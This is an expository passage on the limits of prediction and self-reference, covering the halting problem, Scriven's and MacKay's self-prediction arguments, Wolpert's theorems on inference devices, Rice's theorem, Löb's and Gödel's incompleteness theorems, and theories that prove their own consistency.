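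The word "diagonal" comes from an older arrangement of the proof, which uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every whole number. Each entry records whether that program halts on that number. With a halting predictor, someone could write a program that, on input *n*, halts if program *n* runs forever on *n* and runs forever if program *n* halts on *n*. The new program would differ from each row at the entry on the diagonal, so it couldn't be in the table, although the table contains every program.

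A predictor can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) describes the set of halting programs as undecidable but computably enumerable, which means a computer can list its members one after another. But no general method can recognize all the programs that run forever.

Suppose a predictor never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. It can't answer for the three-line program above, because either answer would be wrong, so the program waits forever for `halts(me)` to finish and never halts. Anyone who knows that the predictor is never wrong can work this out, but the predictor can't report it. A programmer could add this program to the predictor as a special case, but that would create a new predictor, and the same recipe would produce a new program on which it fails.

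The halting theorem applies only where memory is unlimited. A computer whose state fits into *m* bits has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has not halted after 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, and under a deterministic law it will repeat the same steps forever. A larger computer could therefore, in principle, determine whether it ever halts. The argument about the lamp also applies when memory is limited, because the lamp has to remember only one bit. It applies even to the eight-bit world under the contrary law.

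### What the argument needs

The contradiction arises only if the prediction reaches the system before it acts, the system can do the opposite, and the predictor has to give a definite answer. Turing's program meets these conditions without being told the prediction from outside, because it runs the predictor itself. It can wait as long as the predictor takes, since halting has no deadline. The predictor must return True or False, and the program then does the opposite of what was predicted.

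A prediction can be correct if it never reaches the lamp. Suppose an observer outside the world knows its laws and starting state and calculates that the predictor will announce "off". The observer concludes that the lamp will turn on and records this where nothing in the world can read it. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting unknowns. The laws and starting state fix both *P* and *A*. The outside observer's prediction is a third quantity, which the observer can set equal to *A*. A predictor inside the world has only *P*, which the laws may have fixed at a value different from *A*.

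The predictor can also succeed by answering late. At 12:01 it can look at the lamp, or, if it is fast enough, it can answer just before noon, when the circuit no longer has time to respond. Rummens and Cuypers object that allowing this makes the idea of prediction almost meaningless, so they require the predictor to commit to an answer at a set time, early enough for the system to react.

A lamp on a timer is easy to predict because it doesn't react to announced predictions. Planets are almost as easy. Rummens and Cuypers note that the physical work of calculating Jupiter's orbit affects Jupiter, because gravity has unlimited range, but the effect is far too small to matter. Clairaut's calculation of a comet's return also had too small an effect on the comet to matter. Such a prediction might matter now, since Scriven (1965) observes in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that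 it could lead people to intercept and destroy the comet.

If the predictor doesn't have to give a definite answer, it can stay silent. The lamp then stays off, and the predictor can know this in advance. Being vague helps less, because a system can defy any announcement that rules out something it is able to do. Scriven argues that probabilities don't help either. If someone hears that they will pick from a group of options *r* percent of the time, they can pick from it 100 − *r* percent of the time instead. But if *r* is 50, this makes the prediction come true, and a predictor that can give probabilities may be able to exploit that.

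### From announcements to secret predictions

Philosophers first discussed these arguments mostly in connection with free will. In a two-part article of 1950, Karl Popper argued that a physical predictor cannot predict all of its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in the article. Two are about capacity: a predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and it cannot contain enough information about itself. In the other, Popper uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could respond to such questions with an error message and easily predict that it would.

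This reply wouldn't work against Turing's halting theorem, since whether another machine will ever stop is a question about that machine's behavior, and a complete predictor can't refuse to answer it. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers gives a purely logical argument that the unpredictability follows from this theorem. But the theorem is about whether a machine ever stops, with no time limit. Working out what a machine will do at noon takes finitely many steps, so the theorem alone doesn't make that unpredictable.

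The neuroscientist Donald MacKay asked what happens when people read a prediction about their own brains. In *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960), he imagined a scientist who can observe a brain completely and writes a description of it for its owner. If the description is about breathing, reading it might change the person's breathing, but the scientist can allow for this and write a description that becomes correct once read. The scientist can't do this for the part of the brain that stores the description, because that part changes when the person reads and believes it. MacKay concluded that such a description can be valid for the scientist but not for the person, for whom it is "logically indeterminate".

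MacKay's argument does show that if a description matches a person's brain as it was before they read it, they would be wrong to believe that it is still accurate afterward. But a description of the brain *after* reading could be correct if some text happened to produce exactly the state it describes, as in the breathing example. Rummens and Cuypers also object to MacKay's idea of truth. He counts a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it, and by this standard even a prediction that comes true may not count as true.

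Scriven's version works even if the predictor keeps its prediction secret. He calls people contrapredictive if they care more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between their options. Suppose such a person has all the predictor's data and can work out what follows from them before having to choose. The person can then calculate the prediction and do something else. Scriven concludes that the predictor's data must imply either a false prediction or none at all. In his words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He adds that a computer could easily be contrapredictive too.

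One objection is that people might be unable to defy a prediction based on full knowledge of them. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction the psychologist would have made.

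Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the avoider (their name for the contrapredictive person) can both have enough time to calculate. Each has to work out what the other will calculate. Suppose reproducing a calculation always takes one step more than the original. If the predictor has *p* steps available and the avoider has *a*, the predictor can finish only if *p* is at least *a* + 1, and the avoider only if *a* is at least *p* + 1, so they can't both finish.

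They accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider that it can't predict. But for every avoider there could also be a predictor with enough computing power to predict it, and Scriven wanted a single avoider that no predictor could predict. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't help, because the predictor could have unlimited time as well, and then neither would finish. `halts` would also never finish if it worked by running the three-line program, because that program would run `halts`, which would run the program again, and so on.

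The reply succeeds against Scriven's version, but it doesn't affect the halting theorem, which requires only that each predictor fail on some program. It doesn't affect the lamp either, because the lamp reads the announcement and doesn't need to calculate anything. Rummens and Cuypers make a similar point about their own version, in which setting a time for the prediction gives the other system time to respond.

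### Why determinism survives

The lamp and its predictor can both be fully deterministic. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor announces a default answer when it finds no solution. If the default is "off", the predictor announces "off" at 11:59 and the lamp turns on at noon, and the laws and the starting state entail both events. The predictor can know this in advance, but it can't make its announcement agree with what it knows. They argue that Scriven confused what the data imply with what a predictor inside the world can derive and announce.

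Ismael asks why anyone would expect determinism to allow a perfect predictor inside the world. Only the total state of the world fixes the future. In Newtonian physics, a list of facts about particular objects is enough only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and an observer inside the world can't establish that by collecting more such facts. The problem is easier to see in relativity. A flash of light that starts 10 million kilometers away at 11:59 arrives about 33 seconds later, in time to affect the lamp at noon. Nobody beside the lamp at 11:59 can know about the flash, because no signal from it could have reached them yet.

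This explains why determinism doesn't guarantee that a perfect predictor is possible, but a predictor would get the lamp wrong even with complete information. Nothing exists outside the eight-bit world to interfere with it, and the contrary law still makes the memory's prediction wrong. Ismael accepts that information alone wouldn't be enough. Every calculation of what the lamp will do has to take into account the predictor's own announcement, which then makes the result wrong.

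Takács denies that determinism survives, but uses the word differently. Following Popper, Takács takes "scientific determinism" to include the claim that a predictor inside the world could in principle calculate every event. The lamp refutes that claim, but not determinism in the sense that the laws and the state of the world at one time fix everything that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this second idea makes people worry about free will, whether or not any demon could predict what they do. Rummens and Cuypers also deny that unpredictability is enough for freedom, since a simple machine can be contrapredictive.

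### How often a predictor must fail

The diagonal argument produces one failure for each predictor. Adding comments to the three-line program gives infinitely many more programs on which `halts` fails, but they could still be a tiny share of all programs.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) presents a fast algorithm for predicting whether a Turing machine will halt. In the standard model it uses, a machine has *n* states and a tape that has a left end but no right end and starts out filled with 0s. The paper proves that as *n* grows, the share of these machines for which the algorithm gives the right answer approaches 100 percent.

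Some cases are trivial. A machine with *n* states and two symbols has 2*n* instructions, and if these are chosen at random, each has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of leading to the halt state. For large *n*, about 1/*e*², or 13.5 percent, of machines have no instruction that leads there, so they can never halt in the usual way.

Most of the other cases are easy because the head soon runs off the left end of the tape. Until a randomly chosen machine repeats a state, each instruction it uses is equally likely to move the head left or right. The head starts at the left end, so half of all machines run off it at the first step. Only about 8 percent of such random walks last 100 steps, and about 0.8 percent last 10,000. A machine with very many states usually runs for a long time before it repeats one, so it almost always runs off the tape first. The algorithm runs the machine until it either runs off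 the tape or repeats a state. If the machine runs off, the algorithm gives the right answer whether or not that is defined as halting.

The result has little bearing on programs people write, which don't usually stop because of a random walk. It also depends on how the model encodes programs, which Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) examine in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*. An artificial encoding can make almost any halting problem look easy. *Universality and Almost Decidability* calls a set almost decidable if an algorithm can decide membership for a share of the first *n* numbers that approaches 100 percent as *n* grows. Suppose a universal machine runs program *k* when its input is 2ᵏ and halts at once on every other input. It can still run every program, but only 20 of the first million numbers are powers of two, so "halts" is correct for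 nearly all inputs.

With other encodings, every predictor must fail on a fixed share of programs. Suppose each program consists of a header, which selects an interpreter, followed by data for that interpreter. Given any halting predictor, a programmer can write an interpreter that joins its own header to the data, runs the predictor on the resulting program, and does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor then fails on every program with that header. If the header is *c* bits long, these programs make up one in 2ᶜ of the programs of any greater length, so the share never shrinks to zero. It can still be extremely small. The header has to specify an interpreter that contains the predictor, and if that takes 1,000 bits, the argument shows only that the predictor fails on one program in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

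## Wolpert's theorems on devices inside the world they predict

A contrary lamp can make a predictor wrong only because it receives the prediction in time to react. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert proves that a predictor must fail on some question even if nothing in its world reacts to its answers. The proof also covers observing the present and remembering the past.

### Devices as pairs of functions

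Wolpert starts with a set *U* of possible histories. Each history is a complete account of how the world could go under whatever laws it has. Anything that can vary, such as the weather at noon or the position of a switch, is a function on *U*, because each history gives it a value. He writes Γ for the function whose value a device has to find out.

An inference device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the device's starting condition, including the question, any data and the program. The conclusion function *Y* gives its final answer, which is yes in some histories and no in others. The definition doesn't restrict how the device gets from its setup to its answer. A weather computer and the forecaster who types in the question and reads the screen together count as a device, as do an archive and the clerk who searches it.

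Here is a world with four histories:

| History | Setup | Weather at noon | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | "Rain?" | rain | yes |
| *b* | "Rain?" | dry | no |
| *c* | "Dry?" | rain | no |
| *d* | "Dry?" | dry | yes |

A device weakly infers Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, it has a setup that guarantees the right answer to "is Γ equal to γ?". In every history with that setup, the conclusion must be yes if Γ equals γ and no if it doesn't. The device in the table weakly infers the weather. With the setup "Rain?" it concludes yes in the rainy history and no in the dry one, and with the setup "Dry?" it concludes the reverse. If the conclusion in history *c* were yes, the device would no longer weakly infer the weather, because neither setup would guarantee the right answer about whether noon is dry.

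The definition doesn't mention time, so it applies whether the conclusion comes before noon or after.

### The question that defeats a device

If the device in the table is asked Ismael's question, whether its own conclusion is no, the right answer is always the opposite of *Y*. The device is therefore wrong in all four histories, as any device would be in any world. This gives Wolpert's first theorem, that for every device there is a function it does not infer, namely its own conclusion.

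The question can also look like an ordinary one about the future. Wolpert describes a computer in a deterministic universe that gives its answer at, say, 11 o'clock. Consider the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the display reads "yes" at 11. Early in the morning, someone asks the computer whether the universe's state at noon will be outside this set. If the computer answers yes, the noon state will be in the set, and if it answers no, the noon state will be outside it. (The second case assumes that different states at 11 never lead to the same state at noon, which is true of the reversible laws of classical mechanics.) The displayed answer is therefore wrong either way, even if the program contains the correct one.

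Although answering late helps against the lamp, a computer that answers in the afternoon still can't correctly say whether the state at noon was one that would lead it to answer no. The proof holds even in a world with finitely many histories, whereas the halting theorem, to which Wolpert compares his result, needs unlimited memory. It also holds for a device that could solve the halting problem, and it doesn't depend on chaos, quantum theory or the speed of light.

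In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert considers whether Laplace could get around the problem with a team of demons. He could build a second demon to answer the question the first cannot answer correctly, then a third, and have an overseer choose among them. But the overseer and the demons together are also a device with a single final answer, and that device cannot correctly answer the question about its own final answer. The proof applies even if a device has no description of itself.

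### Two devices that try to predict each other

One device may well be able to infer another's conclusion. Wolpert illustrates this with a grid in which every square holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with its spin up or down. Each square is one history. The purple device's setup is the row, and its conclusion is yes if the purple spin is up. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is yes if the yellow spin is up. This table shows only whether the two conclusions in each square are the same or opposite:

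| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | same | same | same |
| Row 2 | opposite | opposite | opposite |
| Row 3 | same | opposite | same |

The purple device infers the yellow one. Row 1 guarantees the right answer to "is the yellow conclusion yes?", and row 2 guarantees the right answer to "is the yellow conclusion no?". To infer the purple device in return, the yellow device would need one column with only "same" and another with only "opposite". But every column crosses rows 1 and 2, so it contains both words. The same is true of a larger grid.

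Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proves that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. Suppose Bob has a setup that guarantees the right answer to "is Alice's answer yes?", and Alice has one that guarantees the right answer to "is Bob's answer no?". If they are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history, Bob's answer must be the same as Alice's and also the opposite of it, which is impossible.

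Devices that are not distinguishable can infer each other. For example, two devices might share a single dial. If their conclusions always agree when the dial is at 1 and always differ when it is at 2, each device infers the other.

Three devices can also infer one another in a circle, even if each pair is distinguishable. Suppose each device has a switch that makes its conclusion match that of the next device when down and reverse it when up. If the laws allow only an even number of switches to be up, the reversals cancel out, and any two switches can still be in any combination. If all eight combinations were possible, some would contain an odd number of reversals and lead to a contradiction.

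The result about pairs is harder to dismiss as a trick than the one about a device's own conclusion, because people often want to predict what somebody else will conclude. It also adds to the number of failures, since Wolpert shows that if a distinguishable device infers yours, there are at least three yes-or-no functions that yours cannot infer.

### Strong inference

Wolpert defines a more demanding relation, strong inference, as a counterpart of the universal Turing machine for devices. Alice strongly infers Bob if, for every setup of Bob's and each of the two questions about his answer ("is it yes?" and "is it no?"), she has a setup that guarantees both that Bob has that setup and that she answers the question correctly. For example, someone who could type any question into a computer and always predict its answer would strongly infer the computer.

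No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose two devices, Alice and Bob, could, and choose any setup *a* for Alice. Bob has a setup *b* that guarantees that Alice has setup *a* and that his answer is the opposite of hers. Alice has a setup that guarantees that Bob has setup *b* and that her answer is the same as his. In any history where she uses it, their answers are both the same and opposite, which is impossible. The proof doesn't need to assume that the two setups can occur together, because hers guarantees his.

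At most one device in a world can therefore strongly infer all the others. Wolpert suggests, "somewhat tongue in cheek", calling this and the theorem about pairs a "monotheism theorem". He also treats the same computer at two different moments as two devices, so no computer could strongly infer all other devices at more than one moment.

### How much error the theorems force

The theorems so far concern what devices can be guaranteed to get right. Wolpert also assigns each history a probability and asks how accurate two devices can be about each other. He codes yes as 1 and no as −1, so the product of a device's conclusion and the right answer is 1 when the device is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. For each question "is Γ equal to γ?", he takes the setup with the highest average, and a device's accuracy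 is the mean of these best scores over all values γ. A device that infers Γ has an accuracy of 1. Tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 0 for a yes-or-no function, and an accuracy of ½ means being right 75 percent of the time, averaged over the questions.

Suppose that two devices each have exactly two setups, that these are equally likely, and that one device's setup is statistically independent of the other's. Their accuracies ε₁ and ε₂ at inferring each other then satisfy

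ε₁ε₂ ≤ ¼

Both devices can reach ½ if each answers one question about the other device perfectly and the second question at chance level. The formulas in Wolpert's proof also imply that the two accuracies add up to at most 1, so if one device is perfect, the other does no better than chance. Wolpert compares the bound on their product to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product, although his framework has no measure of distance or time.

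The bound depends heavily on its conditions. When the setups are not equally likely, Wolpert's formula for the maximum product of the two accuracies simplifies to *pq*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each device's more common setup. If *p* and *q* are both 90 percent, both devices can have an accuracy of 0.9, which means each is right 95 percent of the time on average.

Adding setups also weakens the limit. In a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns where all squares are equally likely, the purple device can be perfect, with one row of only "same" and another of only "opposite". The yellow device can have one column that contains "same" everywhere except in the purple device's "opposite" row, and another that contains "opposite" everywhere except in the "same" row. The yellow device then answers each question correctly 99.9 percent of the time, for an accuracy of 0.998, even though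 the setups are still independent.

Wolpert gives an example showing that if the setups only have to be distinguishable, both accuracies can be arbitrarily close to 1. With one choice of numbers, both devices have their usual setup in 94 percent of cases, and their conclusions then agree. Each of the other three combinations of setups occurs in 2 percent of cases, and the conclusions then differ. Each device is wrong 2 percent of the time. Wolpert writes that chance makes the theorem about pairs "barely true", and that independence restores strong restrictions. But the large grid shows that independence alone isn't enough to restore them.

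The theorem about pairs shows only that at least one of the two devices is not guaranteed to be right. That device may be wrong only in extremely rare histories, so the theorem does not imply any fixed amount of error. A device always gets the question about its own conclusion wrong, but this need not affect its other answers.

### What a device can still find out

Wolpert accepts that his limits are often irrelevant in practice. Few people who use a weather computer, for example, care whether its own conclusion is no. He also proves that for any one function there is a device that infers it, provided the world has at least three histories. In the four-history world, the theorem about a device's own conclusion rules out little. Four histories can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and the device in the table infers only the division into rainy and dry. If each history had its own setup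 and the conclusions stayed the same, the device would infer six of the seven, all except the division by its own conclusion.

This improved device would be no use as a forecaster. To get a guaranteed answer to "will noon be dry?", its user could choose the setup that occurs only in history *c*, where it rains and the conclusion is no. The answer is right because the setup has already fixed the weather. Wolpert's definition counts this as inference, so the existence of a device that infers a function doesn't mean anyone could build a useful one.

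Wolpert criticizes Popper's and MacKay's earlier arguments against self-prediction for being informal and covering only prediction. He calls some of Popper's assumptions formally meaningless. He also rejects MacKay's claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot allow for the effect of that person learning it. Engineers build adaptive controllers that allow for the effects of their own actions, and Richard Bellman's equations for planning do the same. This is a good reply to MacKay's general claim, but it doesn't solve the problem of predicting a contrary lamp.

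### Knowledge as the ability to answer questions

In the paper on knowledge, Wolpert uses devices to address a problem in the logic of knowledge. A standard approach, which goes back to the game theorist Robert Aumann, defines an agent as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every history the agent considers possible. Such an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. If someone truthfully tells it the product of two enormous primes, it must also know the two primes, even if it has no computer to find them. The approach can also count a rock on the Moon as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because the rock's temperature depends on the answer.

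Wolpert instead requires an agent to be able to answer questions about what it knows, which the rock can't do. The agent with the product may be able to answer any question about the product but none about its factors. So under this definition, an agent can know one fact, and know that it implies a second, without knowing the second. The definition therefore suits a small reasoner that has the laws of its world but can't work out all their consequences.

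Wolpert had earlier studied devices whose histories also record which question they are trying to answer. A device that can ask *n* questions and answer each with yes or no has 2*n* possible combinations of question and answer. It would need at least 2*n* questions to ask whether each combination is the actual one, but it has only *n*. So no device with a finite list of questions can even ask everything about its own current question and answer.

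### A complete record and a wrong answer

Wolpert's self-simulating computer seems to conflict with these limits. It ends up with a complete and correct record of an earlier state of the whole world, including itself, so it might seem able to answer any question about that state by looking up the answer.

Suppose the record describes tick 1,000, the computer completes it at tick 10,000, and it then displays yes or no at tick 10,100. The law is deterministic, so each state at tick 1,000 leads to one particular display. "Was the world in a state that leads to the display 'no'?" is therefore a question about tick 1,000. The computer's answer to it must be wrong, even though its record has no errors or gaps.

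To answer most questions, such as whether a certain bit was 1, the computer only has to look in the record. To answer this one, it would have to work out what follows from the recorded state, up to and including its own answer. A step-by-step simulation would have to include the computer's own run of that simulation, so it would never reach the answer. Any shortcut that produced an answer in time would produce the wrong one. The self-simulation lemma guarantees a correct description of one moment, but not a correct answer to every question about what that moment leads to.

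At tick 10,200 the computer can check what it displayed at tick 10,100 and report it correctly. In Wolpert's framework, the computer at the later tick is a different device, and there is again a question about its own new answer that it cannot answer correctly. If every setup at the earlier tick can occur with every setup at the later one, the theorem about pairs also applies. Since the later computer can infer the earlier one's answer, the earlier computer then cannot infer the later one's.

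## What a program can prove about itself

Wolpert's theorems guarantee that a device will be wrong about its own conclusion, but they leave open most other questions about its behavior. People who rely on a program usually have other questions, such as whether it will stop or could ever delete a file. Running the program is a poor way to find out that something will never happen, because the program may run forever. A proof from the program's text can sometimes settle the question.

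### Rice's theorem

A property of behavior, such as never printing the symbol #, depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Containing the letter q is a property of the program's text instead, because a programmer can add a q in a comment without changing what the program does. A text search can check for the letter, but Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no program can correctly decide a property of behavior for every program, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

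The proof uses the same trick as the halting theorem. Suppose that `has_property` always gives the right answer. Let `a` be a program with the property and `b` a program without it, and consider this program:

```
me = "..."    # the program's own text, built as in a quine
if has_property(me): run(b)
else: run(a)
```

If `has_property(me)` returns True, the program behaves like `b` and lacks the property. If it returns False, the program behaves like `a` and has the property, so the answer is wrong in both cases.

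Rice stated his theorem for programs that list sets of numbers. He also proved that the same limit applies when the method only has to be right about programs that halt on every input. But he added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For any yes-or-no question about a single program, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows one that sometimes says "don't know" and is otherwise always right. Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that many questions about simulation and self-simulation are undecidable, but these too may have provable answers in particular cases.

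### A program that proves when it will stop

Here is a program that can prove something about all of its future behavior:

```
count = 0
while count < 1000:
    count = count + 1
    symbol = next_step(job)
    if symbol != "#": print(symbol)
```

The job can be any program. `next_step(job)` runs one step of it and returns the symbol the job would print at that step, or a blank. It keeps the job in a separate part of memory, so the job cannot change `count` or print anything directly.

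The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that `count` equals the number of completed passes and that the program has not printed #. This is true before the first pass. Each pass adds 1 to `count` and prints a symbol only after checking that it isn't #, so the invariant is still true afterwards. The loop ends when `count` reaches 1,000, so the program halts after 1,000 steps of the job and never prints #, whatever the job is.

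The job itself can check this proof. It first obtains the text of the whole program, as a quine does, and confirms that the text contains these five lines and the right definition of `next_step`. Then it checks the proof line by line. The proof doesn't depend on the job's contents, so the programmer can store it inside the job without starting a regress. If obtaining the text takes 200 steps and checking the proof takes 500, at step 700 the program has a proven forecast of its last 300 steps without having simulated any of them.

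A program can find out what happens in 1,000 steps by running a copy of itself for that long, so the proof saves little work here. But if the limit were 10¹⁰⁰ steps, no computer could finish the run, while the proof would need only 97 more digits wherever the limit appears.

This forecast is exact, even though the model of the program behind it is very coarse and tracks only the count and whether a # has appeared. The forecast holds even if the job reads it and tries to print #, because the last line of the loop discards the symbol. This certainty makes the program less flexible, since it also cuts off any job that needed 1,001 steps.

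### Why a reasoner cannot prove that its proofs are sound

The job accepts the forecast because it has checked a proof of it, but a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its axioms are true. A reasoner might therefore try to prove that everything it proves is true.

Let *T* be a theory, meaning a set of axioms that a program can recognize, together with the usual rules of logic. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Numbers can encode texts, as in Turing's notation, so some sentences of arithmetic are about proofs. Logicians write *T* ⊢ *A* when *T* proves *A*, □*A* for the arithmetical sentence "*T* has a proof of *A*", and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ therefore means that *T* is consistent.

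Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931, states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency:

if *T* is consistent, then *T* ⊬ ¬□⊥

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If a theory of this kind proves "if I have a proof of *A*, then *A* is true", it also proves *A* itself:

if *T* ⊢ □*A* → *A*, then *T* ⊢ *A*

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives both theorems from three conditions. First, if *T* proves *A*, it also proves □*A*. Second, *T* proves that if *A* → *B* and *A* are both provable in *T*, so is *B*. Third, *T* proves □*A* → □□*A*, which is the first condition stated inside *T*.

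Löb's proof also needs a sentence *S* that is equivalent in *T* to "if *S* has a proof, then *A*". Gödel's method for constructing such sentences resembles Kleene's method for giving a program its own code. (Kavvos makes the connection explicit by adding a form of Löb's rule to a small programming language, where it gives programs access to their code.) Now suppose that *T* proves □*A* → *A*. Then *T* also proves each of these lines:

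| *T* proves | Reason |
|---|---|
| *S* → (□*S* → *A*) | How *S* was constructed |
| □*S* → (□□*S* → □*A*) | First and second conditions |
| □*S* → □□*S* | Third condition |
| □*S* → □*A* | The two lines above |
| □*S* → *A* | The assumption □*A* → *A* |
| *S* | *S* is equivalent to the line above |
| □*S* | First condition |
| *A* | The line □*S* → *A* |

Gödel's theorem follows if *A* is ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

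A reasoner that proved "whatever I prove is true" would have proved □*A* → *A* for every sentence *A*. By Löb's theorem it would then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent reasoner can prove □*A* → *A* only for sentences it can already prove, so the guarantee adds nothing. This doesn't affect the program with the step counter, which already has a proof of its forecast and doesn't need a guarantee about proofs it hasn't found.

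The theorems give no reason to doubt that a theory is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that they concern proofs within one particular system, and that for many theories there is a conclusive argument for consistency outside that system. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The more serious limitation is that a weaker, less controversial theory cannot prove a stronger one consistent either, since the stronger theory could repeat the proof and so prove its own consistency.

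A reasoner can add "*T* is consistent" to its axioms, but the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it would need another axiom, and so on. The reasoner can also add "*T* is inconsistent" instead. If *T* is consistent, it cannot refute that sentence, so adding it produces no contradiction. The new theory contains *T*, so it proves that it is itself inconsistent, even though it is consistent.

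### Consistency up to a given length

Besides replacing proof with probability, a reasoner can settle for a weaker result in two ways. One is to prove only that it has no *short* proof of a contradiction. Let Con(*n*) be the statement that *T* has no proof of a contradiction that is *n* bits or shorter. *T* could prove Con(*n*) by checking every text of up to *n* bits, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 bits alone.

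*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) describes a much shorter proof, which Pudlák found in the 1980s. A theory cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given complexity, and a short proof cannot contain more complex ones. *T* can therefore prove that the axioms are true under this limited definition and that the rules of logic preserve truth. It follows that every line of a short proof is true, so no line can be 0 = 1. For many theories, including Peano arithmetic and standard set theory, the length of this proof of Con(*n*) grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

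But each length needs its own proof, and these proofs must get longer as *n* grows. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof of Con(*n*) in *T* has length at least *n*^ε, for some positive number ε that depends on the theory. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) notes that this bound implies Gödel's theorem. If *T* could prove Con(*n*) for all *n* at once, it could prove any single case by substituting the number, and the length of that proof would grow only with the number of digits in *n*.

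Pudlák later narrowed the range for one style of proof, in which the writer may name an object after showing that it exists. In that style, the length of the shortest proof of Con(*n*) is between *n*/(log *n*)² and *n*, apart from constant factors. If those factors were 1, ruling out a contradiction among proofs of up to a billion bits would take a proof of between about a million and a billion bits.

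A program can also write these proofs efficiently. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the method works for every *n*. A suitable *T* can therefore prove "for every *n*, *T* has a proof of Con(*n*)", but it can't prove "for every *n*, Con(*n*)". Getting from the first statement to the second requires the assumption that what *T* proves is true.

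Someone who doubts *T* would rather have the proof in a weaker theory. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a skeptic, Ulphia, who accepts only some weak system and wants to know whether it's worth searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Pudlák and others conjecture that proofs of Con(*n*) in a sufficiently weaker theory grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. If so, any proof that Ulphia accepted would rule out only contradictions whose derivations are much shorter than the proof itself, and she might reasonably keep searching. Nobody has proved the conjecture. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

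### Theories that prove their own consistency

The other way is to use a weaker theory of arithmetic. Löb's argument combines proofs into longer ones, which take larger numbers to encode. A theory that cannot prove that there is always a larger number may be too weak to formalize the argument.

The logician Dan Willard built theories of this kind. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) explains that they contain an axiom stating their own consistency. The axiom has to refer to the whole theory, including itself, and Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences makes this possible. Each theory can then trivially prove its own consistency, because that is one of its axioms. The hard part is showing that the axiom doesn't make the theory inconsistent, since adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic would make it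 inconsistent.

Willard's theories can prove their own consistency under the ordinary rules of logic only if they can't prove that every number has a next one. Some of his other theories can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but they can prove their consistency only for semantic tableaux, a more restricted method of proof that doesn't allow intermediate results to be used as lemmas. A natural theory that can also prove that any two numbers have a product can't prove its consistency even for this restricted method.

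Willard's axioms refer to themselves, so Pakhomov looked for a more natural example in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019). His theory has an axiom for each whole number stating that the number exists, but it can't prove that every number has a successor. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and those axioms are all true in some finite world. A contradiction isn't true in any world, so no proof can end in one. Pakhomov shows that a version of this argument works inside the theory itself.

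A reasoner that used such a theory could prove that 1,000 exists and that 1,001 exists, but not that counting can always continue. Pakhomov notes that in his theory, there may not even be a set of all the pairs that combine a member of one set with a member of another. The reasoner could not do most ordinary mathematics. Its proof of consistency would also give it little reassurance, since the proof is only as trustworthy as the theory it comes from.

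### Chaitin's theorem

Even a simple fact about the length of a program can be impossible to prove. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that for every consistent theory *T* with enough arithmetic, there is a number *L* such that *T* cannot prove that any specific string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than *L*. Yet all but finitely many strings do have a complexity greater than *L*.

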